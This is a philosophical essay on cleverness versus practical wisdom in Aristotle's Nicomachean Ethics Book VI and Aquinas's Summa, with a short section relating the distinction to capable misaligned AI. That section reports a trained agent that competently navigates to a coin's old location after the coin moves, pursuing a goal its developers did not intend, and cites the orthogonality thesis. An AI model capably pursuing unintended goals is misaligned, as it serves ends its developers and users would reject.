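# Cleverness without virtue in Aristotle and Aquinas, and the question of capable misaligned AI

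## Ends, means and practical wisdom

Practical wisdom is the virtue of reasoning and acting well in human life as a whole. In *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out whatever leads to a goal, good or bad. The thirteenth-century Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted the distinction and described states that pass for practical wisdom, including false prudence, which aims at a wrong end, and craftiness, which uses false means. Both men wrote about human beings, but their vocabulary has come back into use because engineers now build systems that are very good at reaching goals, and people disagree about what such a system lacks when its goals are wrong.

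Aristotle writes that a bad man, if he is clever, will get by calculation what he set out to get. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, and yet he "will have got for himself a great evil". An example is a swindler who sells retired teachers shares in a nonexistent copper mine. He knows which of them are lonely and which are vain, he spends three years building a reputation before he takes any money, and he has an answer ready for any question an auditor might ask. Then he retires with the money. Nobody who watched him work would call him stupid. One might call him wise, at least about his own affairs, or merely clever, or one might think that so much intelligence makes him worse than an ordinary thief.

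### The two texts

That remark comes from Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which covers the intellectual virtues. Aquinas covers the same ground in the *Summa Theologiae*, his survey of Christian theology, written between about 1265 and 1273. Its Parts are divided into Questions, and the Questions into Articles. Prudence, his name for practical wisdom, takes up Questions 47 to 56 of the second half of the Second Part, which scholars write as II-II. The definitions are in Question 47, available in English as New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*. Question 55 covers craftiness and the other counterfeits of prudence.

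Each Article settles one narrow question in a fixed order. Article 8 of Question 47, for instance, asks whether command is the chief act of prudence. It opens with three objections, which are arguments for the answer Aquinas is going to reject. One of them runs that commanding belongs to the will, that prudence is in the reason, and that command is therefore no act of prudence. Next, under "On the contrary", comes a short citation from an authority on the other side, in this case "the Philosopher", meaning Aristotle. Aquinas's own view starts only at the words "I answer that", and after it he replies to the objections one by one. (To the objection about the will he replies that simply moving something is the will's work, but that command is movement together with a kind of ordering, and ordering belongs to reason.)

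The layout copies a classroom debate, in which students called out objections and the master then gave his ruling. The University of Notre Dame's *The structure of a medieval quaestio* therefore warns readers not to attribute to Aquinas anything that comes before the answer, since the first page of an Article may well state a view he denies.

In his answer to Article 8, Aquinas names the three acts of prudence: counsel, judgment and command. In counsel, a person looks for possible ways to act. In judgment, he decides which of them are sound, and in command he applies that decision to what he does. Aquinas ranks command highest because the purpose of reasoning about action is to act.

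The English word "prudence" is a misleading translation of *prudentia* because it suggests caution and care with money, and *prudentia* means neither. McCabe (1986), in *Aquinas on Good Sense*, takes a better translation, "good sense", from Jane Austen. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet has good sense and grows in it. Her friend Charlotte lacks it, though she marries the dreadful Mr Collins for reasons we would call prudential.

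### Ends and means

An end is what someone is after, and a means is what he does to get it. Ends and means form chains. The swindler forges a geologist's report to win the teachers' trust, wants their trust for the sake of their money, and wants the money for the life he means to lead on the coast. Aristotle's ethics begins with the end where such chains stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* gives three conditions for this highest end: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. Aristotle thinks everyone agrees to call it *eudaimonia*, happiness or living well, but that people disagree about what it consists in. His own answer is a lifetime of using reason in accordance with virtue. Aquinas speaks of a person's last end, the thing he wants for its own sake and orders his whole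 life towards.

"Means" covers more than tools and intermediate steps. Suppose two neighbours ask a third to settle a quarrel over a fence, and the third wants a just settlement. He has to work out what would be just between these two people. Aristotle counts this as reasoning towards an end too, although the man is not looking for an instrument. Not every end is a last end, either. As McCabe points out, what one deliberation takes for granted may be the conclusion of an earlier one. For example, the copper mine is the swindler's aim this year because he had already worked out which kind of fraud pays best.

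If prudence is about means, something else has to supply the ends. Aristotle says good character supplies them. A person's virtue sets the goal, and his practical wisdom finds the way to reach it. Aquinas agrees that prudence does not set the ends, but he traces them to something more basic than character. He holds that human beings naturally grasp the first principles of action, and he calls this grasp synderesis. It plays the same role in practical reasoning that the grasp of basic logical truths plays in theoretical reasoning. Synderesis sets the ends, the moral virtues incline a person towards them, and prudence works out how to reach them. On this view the swindler cannot plead ignorance of the most general principles, so the problem must lie in what he has come to want and what he lets himself count as good.

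### Virtue, practical wisdom and craft

*Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024) gives a minimal definition of virtue, meant to fit both Aristotle and Aquinas, as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, in varying circumstances, in a way that perfects the one who has it. People acquire a virtue by repeated action, and a single good act does not prove that they have it. Aristotle observes that doing what the law requires unwillingly or unknowingly does not make someone just. The just person chooses just acts for their own sake. The swindler may have kept every promise he made during his three years of preparation, but he was never honest in that time because he did not keep them for the sake of honesty.

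Some virtues belong to character and others to intellect. Virtues of character, such as courage, temperance and justice, are settled ways of feeling and wanting. A courageous person fears a danger about as much as it warrants, while a coward fears it too much and a rash person too little. Virtues of intellect are states in which a person reliably reaches the truth. Aristotle lists five: craft, scientific knowledge, practical wisdom, philosophic wisdom, and an intuitive grasp of first principles.

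A person can have one of the five without the others. Aristotle remarks that young people become good geometers, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it depends on long experience of particular cases. The philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew difficult and remarkable things but could not see what was to their own advantage. Aristotle's example of a practically wise man is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Aristotle therefore rejected the claim that intelligence in one area guarantees good sense about life, before any question of wickedness arises.

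Practical wisdom differs from the others on the list in that it concerns conduct as a whole and involves desire. Aquinas says that a general who reasons well towards victory is prudent in warfare, but only someone who reasons well about right conduct as a whole is prudent without qualification. According to Aristotle, thought by itself moves nothing; choice comes from thought and desire together, and a good choice needs true reasoning and right desire. Aquinas calls the second requirement right appetite, meaning desire and will directed to ends that really are good, and he holds that nobody applies right reason to action without it.

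Craft, the intellectual virtue that most resembles the swindler's talent, has no such requirement. A craft aims at a product distinct from the making of it, as a builder aims at a house, whereas good action is its own end. Aristotle also distinguishes craft from practical wisdom by how each treats deliberate mistakes. A mason who lays a crooked course on purpose, perhaps to show an apprentice what one looks like, is a better mason than one who cannot lay it straight. But in practical wisdom, as in the moral virtues, a deliberate mistake is worse than an accidental one, so it is worse to betray a friend knowingly than to let him down by a blunder. Aquinas explains this difference by the three acts. Craft is complete in judgment, and the mason's judgment was sound, but prudence is complete only in command, and the man who knowingly does wrong has failed in command.

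Aquinas grants that some crafts, such as medicine and navigation, have no fixed way of reaching their ends and call for counsel much as prudence does. Craft still differs from practical wisdom because we can judge a navigator's skill without asking why he wants to reach the port. People who admire the swindler's patience and timing are judging him in the same way.

### The practical syllogism

A practical syllogism sets out the reasoning behind an action. It starts from a good to be achieved, finds that good in the situation at hand, and concludes in an action or a decision to act. The starting point, in Aristotle's formula, is that the end "is of such and such a nature". His remarks about diet supply the material for an example:

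1. The end is health, and health is such and such a condition of the body.
2. Light meat is easy to digest and brings about that condition.
3. Chicken is light meat.
4. So, chicken for dinner.

Aristotle uses the example to show how much depends on knowing particulars. A man who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not get healthy, while a man who knows only that chicken is good for him probably will. People can be mistaken about either the general rule or the particular case. In another example, one person does not know that heavy water is bad, and another knows this but does not realise that the water in front of him is heavy.

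Neither mistake involves line 1. If we replace it with "the end is to live on other people's savings", the rest of a syllogism can be just as logical: lonely people trust a man who remembers their birthdays, Mrs Hale is lonely and her birthday is on Tuesday, so send flowers. McCabe points out that the same rules of argument govern thinking about how to get an uncle his Christmas present and thinking about how to murder him. On his reading of Aquinas, though, only the logic is neutral. He takes cunning to be a degenerate form of practical reasoning, not the same ability as good sense put to a different use, because people can be unreasonable without being illogical. Anyone who thinks reason is only about means will reject this.

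McCabe, drawing on the philosopher Anthony Kenny, also shows that practical inference has its own logic. "If I use the Hoover the carpet will be clean; I want it clean; so I'll use the Hoover" has the shape "if p then q; q; therefore p", which is a fallacy in theoretical reasoning. It is acceptable in practical reasoning because the reasoner only needs an action that will achieve his purpose, even if a broom might also have done. But new information can overturn a good practical argument, though never a valid deduction. Someone who wants to get to London has reason to take the London train, until he remembers that trains always make him sick.

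No rule gives a complete list of the facts that could overturn a plan, so a person who reasons well about action has to stay alert to them. Which facts he treats as overturning the plan depends on what else he cares about. Most people would abandon a plan if they realized it would ruin the people who trusted them. The swindler knows his plan will do this and continues anyway. His character therefore affects not only line 1 but also which considerations he weighs at every later step, which makes it harder than it first seemed to describe him as a sound reasoner who merely started in the wrong place.

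### Why the distinction has come up about AI

A misaligned AI is a system whose behaviour serves goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old place. People understandably describe such cases using Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom, and developers have drawn on it too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. It asks for "practical wisdom" by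 name, and a commentary in Lawfare identified the judgment it describes with Aristotle's *phronesis*. Behind this is a worry that more capability will not bring better goals. Philosophers of AI have made that worry more precise in the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Followers of Aquinas have different doubts. At a conference in Rome in March 2026, reported in Mares's *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, the Dominican Alejandro Crosthwaite objected that "virtue is not correct output". He argued that a language model does not deliberate and has no will, which would mean that it can be neither wise nor wicked.

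## Cleverness in Aristotle as the power to hit any target

Aristotle introduces cleverness in chapter 12 of Book VI (VI.12), while answering a complaint that practical wisdom is useless. He explains the complaint by comparison with medicine. A healthy man does healthy things because he is healthy, and studying medicine would not make him any better at them. In the same way, a good man does just and noble things because of his character, so it is hard to see what he gains by knowing about them. A man who is not yet good does not seem to need practical wisdom either, since he can take advice from someone who has it, just as most of us consult a doctor when we want to be well and do not study medicine.

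Aristotle replies in part that virtue makes a person's choice right, but that the steps which carry out the choice belong to "another faculty". He explains what he means in the next dozen or so lines, which contain most of what he says about cleverness.

### The passage in VI.12

Aristotle describes a power (*dynamis*) that people call cleverness, which enables someone to do the things that lead to the target he has set himself, and to hit it. The Greek for target is *skopos*, the mark an archer shoots at, and Aristotle puts no limit on what it may be. In Book V he says that the same power or science covers opposites, whereas a settled state does not. Health, for example, makes people walk only as the healthy do. Because cleverness is a power, it can serve opposite targets. A swindler's patience and his ability to spot lonely people would have served him just as well if he had been raising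 money for a hospice.

Aristotle says that cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but is *panourgia*, villainy, if the target is bad. Ross translates *panourgia* as "smartness", which is mild for a word formed from the Greek for "all" and "deed" and used of a man who would do anything. (Aquinas later made use of both Greek words.) Nothing here suggests that a bad target weakens the power. The target affects only whether cleverness is praised and what it is called.

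Translators disagree about whom Aristotle calls clever in the next sentence. In Ross's version, he explains why "we call even men of practical wisdom clever or smart". In Peters's version, *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence*, he says that we apply the word "clever" to both the prudent man and the villain. According to Greenwood (1909), whose edition *Nicomachean Ethics VI* lists the variants, the manuscripts read that we call the practically wise "clever and villainous". Some editors added a second Greek "the", which makes the villains a separate group whom we also call clever, and Peters's English fits their text. Greenwood's own translation differs from both, and reads that we call able men practically wise or villainous, as the case may be.

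The doctrine survives because, in every version, the wise man and the villain share a power. The versions differ in the kind of remark Aristotle is making. In Peters, he is sorting people into classes. On the manuscripts' wording, he is explaining why people sometimes apply a word for rogues to someone who is in fact wise. They notice that he gets what he is after before they notice what it is. Aristotle has just tied villainy to a bad target, so he can hardly approve of this usage, but he can report it. Reading him as reporting it is safer because the manuscripts lack the extra word.

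Aristotle then says that practical wisdom is not the same as cleverness but cannot exist without it. A well-meaning man who bungles everything he attempts therefore lacks practical wisdom, just as a swindler does.

Aristotle next discusses the "eye of the soul." In the previous chapter he said that experience gives older people an eye with which they see correctly. Now he adds that this eye does not acquire its formed state without virtue. His term for a formed state, *hexis*, is the one he uses for the virtues themselves, and here he contrasts it with a mere power. Peters takes the eye to be cleverness itself, so that a person has one eye for practical matters and virtue brings it to its proper condition. Virtue is needed, Aristotle says, because the first premise of a practical syllogism is evident only to a good person. Wickedness deceives people about this premise, so the villain also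 reasons from a starting point, but the wrong one. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

### The word and the idea before Aristotle

Aristotle's word for cleverness, *deinotes*, had a bad reputation, but he used it neutrally. The adjective *deinos* means terrible or fearsome, then formidable, and so very good at something, especially at speaking. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that the sophist Prodicus scolds him for praising a man as "wise and *deinos*", because what is *deinos* is bad. In court the noun was close to an accusation. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* (Piñeros Glasscock 2019) cites a speech by the fifth-century orator Antiphon in which a defendant asks the jury to attribute his mistakes to inexperience, not dishonesty, and anything he says well to truthfulness, not *deinotes*. Piñeros Glasscock therefore prefers to translate the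 noun as "cunning", though he agrees that Aristotle uses it neutrally and reserves *panourgia* for the bad form.

Plato described intelligence put to bad ends before Aristotle had terms for it. In Book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates says that most virtues resemble those of the body, since people acquire them by habit and practice, but that the power of thought never loses its strength and becomes useful or harmful depending on which way it faces. His example is people who are called wicked but clever. Such a man has a small soul with very keen sight. He sees the way to his ends well, but his sight serves evil, so the sharper it is, the more harm he does. Socrates suggests that the pleasures of eating and the like hang on these men like lead weights and pull their gaze downwards. If someone had cut the weights away in childhood, the same men would have seen the truth as keenly as they see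 what they now pursue.

Plato also uses the image of the eye of the soul, later in the same book. He and Aristotle agree that the rogue is not blind. But Plato thinks the rogue already has the power whose proper exercise is wisdom, and that it is pointed the wrong way. Aristotle calls the power that can point either way "cleverness" and keeps "practical wisdom" for what it becomes in a good person, so in his terms the rogue has no practical wisdom at all.

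Another remark of Plato's is closer to Aristotle's vocabulary. In the *Menexenus* (247a), Socrates recites a funeral speech in which the fallen soldiers tell their sons that all knowledge, when separated from justice and the rest of virtue, is plainly *panourgia* and not wisdom. Cicero repeats this in *De Officiis* (I.63), written in 44 BC, and credits Plato. He translates *panourgia* as *calliditas*, cunning, and adds that, likewise, a spirit ready for danger should be called reckless rather than courageous if it acts from its own desire and not for the common good.

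The soldiers in the *Menexenus* give their sons only two names for knowledge, wisdom and villainy, and they call any knowledge without justice villainy. Aristotle's "cleverness" falls between the two and gives him a word for what the swindler and Pericles have in common.

### Cleverness and its neighbours

For Aristotle, a craft involves true reasoning about how to make its product. Forging a geologist's report is roughly a craft, since the forger has to know about paper, stamps and the way geologists write, and the swindler can hire someone who knows these things. Deciding to use a forged report, and which teacher should see it, takes cleverness rather than the forger's craft. Cleverness has no product of its own and works toward whatever target its owner sets. Aristotle also counts craft, but not cleverness, among the five virtues of the intellect.

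In VI.9, Aristotle argues by elimination that good deliberation (*euboulia*) is a kind of correctness in thinking a matter through. It is not scientific knowledge, because people don't inquire into what they already know. It is not a knack for guessing, because guesses are quick and need no reasoning, while people deliberate for a long time and hold that one should do it slowly and then act fast. Nor is it opinion, because someone with an opinion has already finished inquiring.

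Deliberation can be correct in several ways, and a bad man who calculates how to achieve a great evil is correct in one of them. Aristotle doesn't call this good deliberation, because to have deliberated well is a good thing. He also excludes reaching the right conclusion by a false step, as when a man with an injured back rests it because his horoscope told him to, and reasoning soundly but taking far too long. Cleverness requires only that a person achieve his aim, while good deliberation requires the right end, the right manner and the right time.

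The manuscripts of VI.9 do not describe the bad man as clever. Ross's translation does, which would make this an earlier appearance of the same power. Greenwood prints the manuscripts' text, in which the man arrives at what he set himself "to see", and lists "if he is clever" as a conjecture by the scholar Apelt. The bad man still fits the definition in VI.12, since he hits a target he chose, but the reader has to make the connection.

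Aristotle allows that people can deliberate well towards a particular end as well as towards the end of life as a whole. The swindler still does not count as good at deliberating about fraud, because Aristotle earlier requires that the end be a good one when we call someone practically wise about a particular matter, and his examples of narrower ends are health and strength. The swindler's deliberation has a kind of correctness, but it is not good deliberation even of the restricted sort.

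A weak-willed person decides on one thing, but appetite leads him to do another. In Book VII, chapter 10, Aristotle says that nobody can be both practically wise and weak-willed, because practical wisdom requires action as well as knowledge. A clever person, however, can be weak-willed. Aristotle says such a person is sometimes mistaken for a wise one because cleverness and practical wisdom are close in their reasoning, though they differ in choice. He compares the weak man to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but never uses them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its bad laws. The swindler resembles the city with bad laws. He would have been weak-willed if he had firmly resolved to save the teachers' money for the coast and then gambled it away.

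In VI.13, Aristotle says that cleverness stands to practical wisdom as natural virtue stands to virtue in the strict sense. By natural virtues he means the good traits that people seem to have from birth. Children and animals may be fearless, for example, but such traits do harm without intelligence. He compares someone who has these traits but lacks intelligence to a strong body moving without sight, which falls heavily, or "strongly" in the literal Greek.

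Natural virtue and cleverness together do not make full virtue. Aristotle compares natural virtue to a strong body that needs sight, but the sight he has in mind is *nous*, intelligence or reason, and he does not say that cleverness will do. If a burglar has been fearless since childhood and is also clever, his cleverness only makes him better at burglary. Aristotle adds that a man may have one natural virtue and not another, while someone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues of character, so we cannot tell from the burglar's natural courage and cleverness whether he is just.

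### Finding the means or carrying out the decision

It is still unclear whether cleverness is skill in finding means or skill in carrying out a decision. A man might design brilliant frauds but stammer when he has to carry them out, while his partner could never have thought of the plan but can talk his way past any question. The first man is clever in the first sense, and his partner in the second.

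Earlier in VI.12, Aristotle says that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes right the things that lead to it. Scholars have usually taken this to mean that practical wisdom finds the means. Cleverness would then be a morally neutral skill in finding means to any goal. Some go further and credit Aristotle with the view, associated with David Hume, that reason's only practical role is to find means to goals we already have. Piñeros Glasscock traces this interpretation to Julius Walter in 1874 and says Jessica Moss has recently made an impressive case for it.

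Two of the English translations encourage this reading. Just before defining cleverness, Aristotle assigns the steps that carry out a choice to another faculty. In Peters's translation, this faculty has "to decide what is proper to be done", and in Greenwood's, its work is "to understand" what has to happen. The Greek sentence has a verb for doing but none for deciding or understanding.

Piñeros Glasscock defends the other reading by appealing to the complaint that opens the chapter. If practical wisdom only finds the right means, the complaint stands, because anyone who lacks it can ask someone else what the right means are. On this reading, Aristotle must therefore be adding the ability to carry out those means when he turns to cleverness.

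His example is a woman whose brother and sister-in-law have both been out of work for months, with interest building up on their loans and children still at school. The brother is stubborn and proud and will probably refuse help. After thinking about it for several weeks, she decides to offer him money. She has now made a choice in Aristotle's sense, but almost everything that could go wrong is still ahead of her. She doesn't yet know which words to use, or whether to raise the matter at once or sound him out first, and she couldn't have decided in advance because it depends on how he reacts. She goes to his house, talks to him briefly, sees that it won't work there, and takes him out to lunch to make him more receptive to the idea.

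The lunch is a step towards carrying out a choice she has already made. This makes sense of an odd phrase in the Greek, where Aristotle speaks of things people do for the sake of a choice. Normally he says that we choose for the sake of a goal.

Piñeros Glasscock rejects as too easy the reply that the example already answers the critic because a wise person's advice is of little use to anyone who lacks her judgment. "Offer him money" is poor advice for someone who cannot tell when to stop talking, but the same is true in medicine, where a patient who learns that he needs his appendix out cannot do the operation himself. Besides, a tactless brother-in-law who followed the advice and happened to find the right words every time would still not be acting generously.

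He argues that acting well depends on whether the action expresses the agent's own grasp of its point. He contrasts speaking Spanish with hitting a hole-in-one. A beginner with a hopeless swing can hit a hole-in-one as good as anybody's. But someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish conversation at the next table has not spoken Spanish, because the sounds don't come from knowledge of the language. Health is like the hole-in-one, since a patient who takes the right pill out of fear of her doctor still gets well. Acting well is like speaking Spanish, since it requires the agent's own understanding, which advice cannot supply.

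Cleverness on this account is the ability to act under the guidance of an aim. The clever person acts as she does because she sees how her actions lead to her target, as a doctor sees what it is about a pill that cures. She can do this even when her aim is right only on the surface. Piñeros Glasscock imagines someone who offers her brother financial help in order to avoid public censure. She may handle the offer over lunch as skilfully as a generous sister would. But she cares about how the offer looks, so if he refuses in front of the whole family, she has already achieved her aim. A generous sister would have to try again, because he still needs the money.

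The definition of cleverness supports this reading, since the first thing Aristotle says the clever person can do is act. The end of VI.13 also supports it, since he says there that practical wisdom "makes us do the things that lead to the end". The difficulty is that, in the manuscripts, the clever person hits "them", meaning the steps towards the target, and Greenwood accordingly translates that cleverness discovers "what those means are". Piñeros Glasscock also keeps "them", but he argues that hitting must mean succeeding, because Aristotle mentions the doing before the hitting, and people do not discover a plan after carrying it out. An editor's conjecture, "it", would have suited him better, because hitting the target can only mean succeeding, but he does not adopt the conjecture because it lacks manuscript support.

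His account of the phrase "for the sake of the choice" is less secure. As far as he knows, Aristotle speaks this way nowhere else. Other scholars take "choice" to mean the goal of the choice, or take the things in question to be for the sake of virtue. He replies that if "choice" only means its goal, Aristotle announces a fresh start and then repeats what he said a few lines earlier. That is a fair point, but his argument depends heavily on one phrase.

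Weakness of will looks like a more serious problem. If cleverness is skill in carrying out decisions, a clever person should not fail to carry them out, but Aristotle says that some do. Piñeros Glasscock gives two answers. A clever person may abandon some decisions too easily but execute superbly those he keeps. Or his cleverness may serve an aim he never decided on, as when a man resolves not to sleep with another man's wife and then arranges the affair with great skill. The second answer has some support in VI.9, where the weak-willed man, like the bad one, gets what he set before himself. But he gets it there by calculation, which is how people find means.

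Piñeros Glasscock takes the executive reading too far when he says that cleverness covers only carrying out decisions, while practical wisdom also covers deliberation. Aristotle places cleverness beside practical wisdom in the part of the soul that forms opinions, and in Book VII he says that the two are close in their reasoning. One could answer that carrying out a decision is itself a way of reasoning, as Piñeros Glasscock believes Aristotle thought. But Piñeros Glasscock also holds that the power to follow an aim is the same in deliberation and in execution, so anyone who can act under an aim's guidance can also deliberate under it. That leaves little reason to exclude deliberation from cleverness. The definition in VI.12 requires the clever person to be able to act and succeed, which the man at the desk cannot do, but it does not rule out deliberating as well. His partner at the door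 does both, working out his next answer while he gives the last one.

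## Can a bad person be practically wise?

Aristotle's verdict seems easy to apply to the swindler, who wants the wrong thing and so starts from a mistake about how to live. It is harder to say what is wrong with someone who shows no such mistake in anything she says. Suppose a woman manages a home for people with dementia. She wrote its training manual on sedatives, and other homes use it because it is good. When a nurse asks her about a resident, Mr Dunne, she correctly answers that he is restless because he is frightened, and that he needs somebody to sit with him rather than a pill. Then she gives him the pill because sitting with him is tedious. She does not struggle over it or make excuses, and when the nurse objects, she agrees.

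The manager knows what is right and does not care. Aristotle has to say that she lacks practical wisdom, but it is not obvious which step of his argument shows it.

### The argument in VI.12

Aristotle argues in a few lines, and one premise has to be supplied for him:

1. Practical reasoning starts from a view of the end, that is, of what is best.
2. A practically wise person reasons from a true view of it.
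3. What is truly best is evident only to a good person.
4. So nobody is practically wise without being good.

Aristotle does not state premise 2, but it follows from his definition of practical wisdom in VI.5 as a true and reasoned state concerned with human goods. He supports premise 3 by claiming that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action, and VI.5 describes how this happens. Pleasure and pain spoil judgments about what to do, because someone ruined by pleasure no longer sees the end he ought to act for. They do not spoil every belief, so a glutton can still do geometry. Aristotle also explains the Greek word for temperance, *sophrosune*, as meaning that it preserves practical wisdom.

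If vice blinds people, it follows that vicious people do not see the right end, but not that only good people see it, as premise 3 says. Many people are neither vicious nor fully good. The weak-willed man, for example, resolves on the right thing and fails to do it, so he must have some view of the right end. *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action* (De Sousa, 2024) argues that such people can aim at fine ends, but that only fully virtuous people can aim at them for their own sakes. On that reading, premise 3 should say that only a good person sees the end as worth pursuing for itself. The argument still works if practical wisdom requires seeing the end in that way.

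The manager is a problem for premise 3 in either form. Pleasure has not ruined her, and she will say, correctly, that Mr Dunne's comfort matters for its own sake. Aristotle's best answer is that the starting point of a person's practical reasoning is the one she acts from. The manager can recite a syllogism that begins with the good of the residents, but she gives the pill because of one that begins with the goal of a quiet shift. Aristotle knows that people can say true things without grasping them. In VI.8 he says that young people have no conviction about the first principles of philosophy and "merely use the proper language". In Book VII he compares weak-willed people who say the right things to actors speaking their lines.

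This answer saves the premise but makes it less informative. If nobody counts as seeing the good until she pursues it, then bad people are blind to it by definition. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell tries to give the claim more substance. He holds that a virtuous person's sensitivity to what a situation requires is a kind of knowledge, and that someone whom the situation leaves unmoved does not fully share her view of it. On his view, the manager and a kind nurse see different things when they look at Mr Dunne, even if they describe him in the same words. That may be true, but our only evidence of what the manager sees is her words and her conduct, and her conduct is what the difference in sight was supposed to explain.

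Aristotle also has a more modest description of the manager. In VI.10 he distinguishes practical wisdom, which issues commands, from understanding (*sunesis*), which only judges soundly what somebody else says about practical matters. The manager judges well what the nurse says. Aristotle does not say that a bad person could have understanding alone, and in VI.11 he remarks that we credit the same people with both. But the distinction lets him deny that she has practical wisdom without claiming that she got anything wrong.

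### The converse claim and the threat of a circle

In VI.13 Aristotle adds that nobody is good in the strict sense without practical wisdom. He says that everyone who defines virtue describes it as according with the right rule, and that in these matters the right rule is practical wisdom. But a state of character might accord with the rule by luck or obedience, so he also requires that the rule be present in the person. A nurse who means well and follows the manager's manual to the letter does what a good nurse would do, but she relies on someone else's judgment. Socrates had gone further and held that the virtues are forms of knowledge. Aristotle agrees that they require practical wisdom but denies that they consist in it.

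Together the two claims imply that a person is practically wise if and only if she is good. According to *No virtues, no prudence* (2020), medieval readers inherited them as a puzzle, two theses that seemed incompatible. But two things can depend on each other without a vicious circle, just as a man becomes a husband only when someone becomes his spouse. The circle would be vicious if Aristotle proved each claim from the other, but he proves the first from the starting points of reasoning and the second from the right rule. It would also be vicious if people had to finish acquiring virtue before they could begin on practical wisdom, and the reverse. Instead, they begin with natural virtue and cleverness, which do not require each other, and improve both by practice under people who know better. That is why Aristotle tells us in VI.11 to attend to the undemonstrated sayings of the old and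 experienced as much as to proofs.

Later followers of Aquinas gave a different account of how prudence begins. Osborne (2010), in *Thomas and Scotus on Prudence without All the Major Virtues*, reports that Cajetan, the sixteenth-century commentator on Aquinas, traced it back to natural reason. On Cajetan's account, people know the ends of human life in outline before they have any virtue, and prudence begins when they look for the means to those ends.

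The circle is a more serious problem when someone asks how to tell who is wise. Aristotle defines virtue partly by what a practically wise person would decide, and the practically wise person has a true view of the end, which is evident only to good people. If we tell the swindler that his end is bad and he asks how anyone knows, the answer that good people can see it gives him nothing he can check. Aristotle has other arguments about happiness, including one in Book I from the kind of life distinctive of human beings, but he also says there that a student of ethics needs a good upbringing to follow the subject. He seems to accept that his arguments cannot persuade some people. The manager is not one of them, since she agrees with good people about everything.

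### Does reason grasp the goal?

How we explain the manager's fault depends on an old dispute about where goals come from. If character alone sets them and reason only finds the means, her reason may be perfectly sound and the fault lies in what she wants. If reason also has to grasp the goal, her reason may be at fault too.

The first view, the Humean reading, is that virtue sets a person's ends and practical wisdom works out how to achieve them. Its main text is VI.12, where Aristotle says that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes right what leads to it. VI.13 ends with a similar division. In Book III he adds that people deliberate about what leads to ends and not about the ends themselves, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. In Book VII he says that argument does not teach the starting points of action, and that virtue, natural or acquired by habit,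 gives right opinion about them. Jessica Moss defends a version in which the ends come from habit, which shapes the non-rational part of the soul so that certain things come to appear good.

On the other side, Aristotle calls Pericles practically wise in VI.5 because he could see what was good, which sounds like a grasp of ends. At the end of VI.9, he describes good deliberation as correctness about what conduces to "the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". If "of which" refers to the end, that settles the matter, but the Greek is ambiguous and the phrase may refer to what conduces to the end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* cites a line from the *Metaphysics* in which desire follows opinion, rather than the reverse, because thinking is the starting point. It adds that Aristotle lets people deliberate about an end when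 they consider it as a means to a further end. David Wiggins, a leading critic of the Humean reading, argues that much deliberation consists in working out what a vague end amounts to. For example, a daughter who wants her father to have a good old age still has to use reason to decide what would count as one.

In *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, Piñeros Glasscock disputes the Humeans' reading of their main text. They take "virtue makes the target right" to mean that virtue alone makes it right. But a few lines later Aristotle uses the same construction to say that virtue makes the choice right, and at the end of VI.13 he says that no choice is right without practical wisdom. The construction therefore does not show that virtue works alone. Similarly, Piñeros Glasscock argues, it is true to say that one part of the brain regulates fear and another regulates hunger, even though the two parts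 depend on each other.

This shows that the main text does not require the Humean reading, though the passages in Books III and VII still support it. The argument of VI.12 does not depend on which reading is right, because premise 3 requires only that nobody has a true view of the end without virtue, and both sides accept that. They differ over how to describe the manager. An anti-Humean will look for something she has failed to understand, while a Humean can say that habit never made the residents' good appear good to her and that her correct opinions came from textbooks.

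### Aquinas on starting points and commands

Aquinas argues in *Summa Theologiae* I-II 58.5 that every intellectual virtue except prudence can exist without moral virtue. Prudence is right reason about actions, and actions are particular, so a prudent person needs particular starting points as well as universal ones. Everyone knows some universal ones by nature, such as that one should do no evil. But passion can destroy a universal principle in a particular case. When desire overcomes a man, what he desires seems good to him, even though it goes against his own general judgment.

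Moral virtue protects a person by making right judgment about ends "connatural" to him, or second nature. An honest cashier who finds an extra banknote in the till sees that it isn't hers without having to deduce this from a principle. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark from Book III that how the end appears to each person depends on what sort of person he is.

One objection in the Article is that reason comes before appetite and so cannot depend on it. Aquinas replies that each comes first in a different respect. Reason has to apprehend an end before a person can want it, but the person has to want it before reason looks for the means. Since prudence is concerned with finding the means, it depends on desire for the end.

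This argument fits a man overcome by lust or anger better than it fits the manager. No passion overcomes her when she reaches for the pills, and her judgment about Mr Dunne's particular case is correct. (Aquinas faces the same difficulty on a larger scale with the demons, who have no bodily passions.) His second argument is stronger. In II-II 47.13, *Whether prudence can be in sinners*, he compares prudence with faith. A sinner can have faith because faith consists in knowledge alone, but prudence also commands right actions, which requires right appetite. The manager takes counsel and judges, but she does not command the right action.

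The same Article describes her fairly exactly. Aquinas mentions a man who deliberates soundly and reaches the right verdict, even on how to live, but never turns that verdict into an effective command. He says that such a man has true but imperfect prudence, and that only the wicked have it in this form. Aquinas thus concedes that a wicked man can judge correctly how to live. He concedes less in a reply at the end of the Article, where he says that sinners do not perfectly take good counsel about their whole lives, since they do not carry it into effect.

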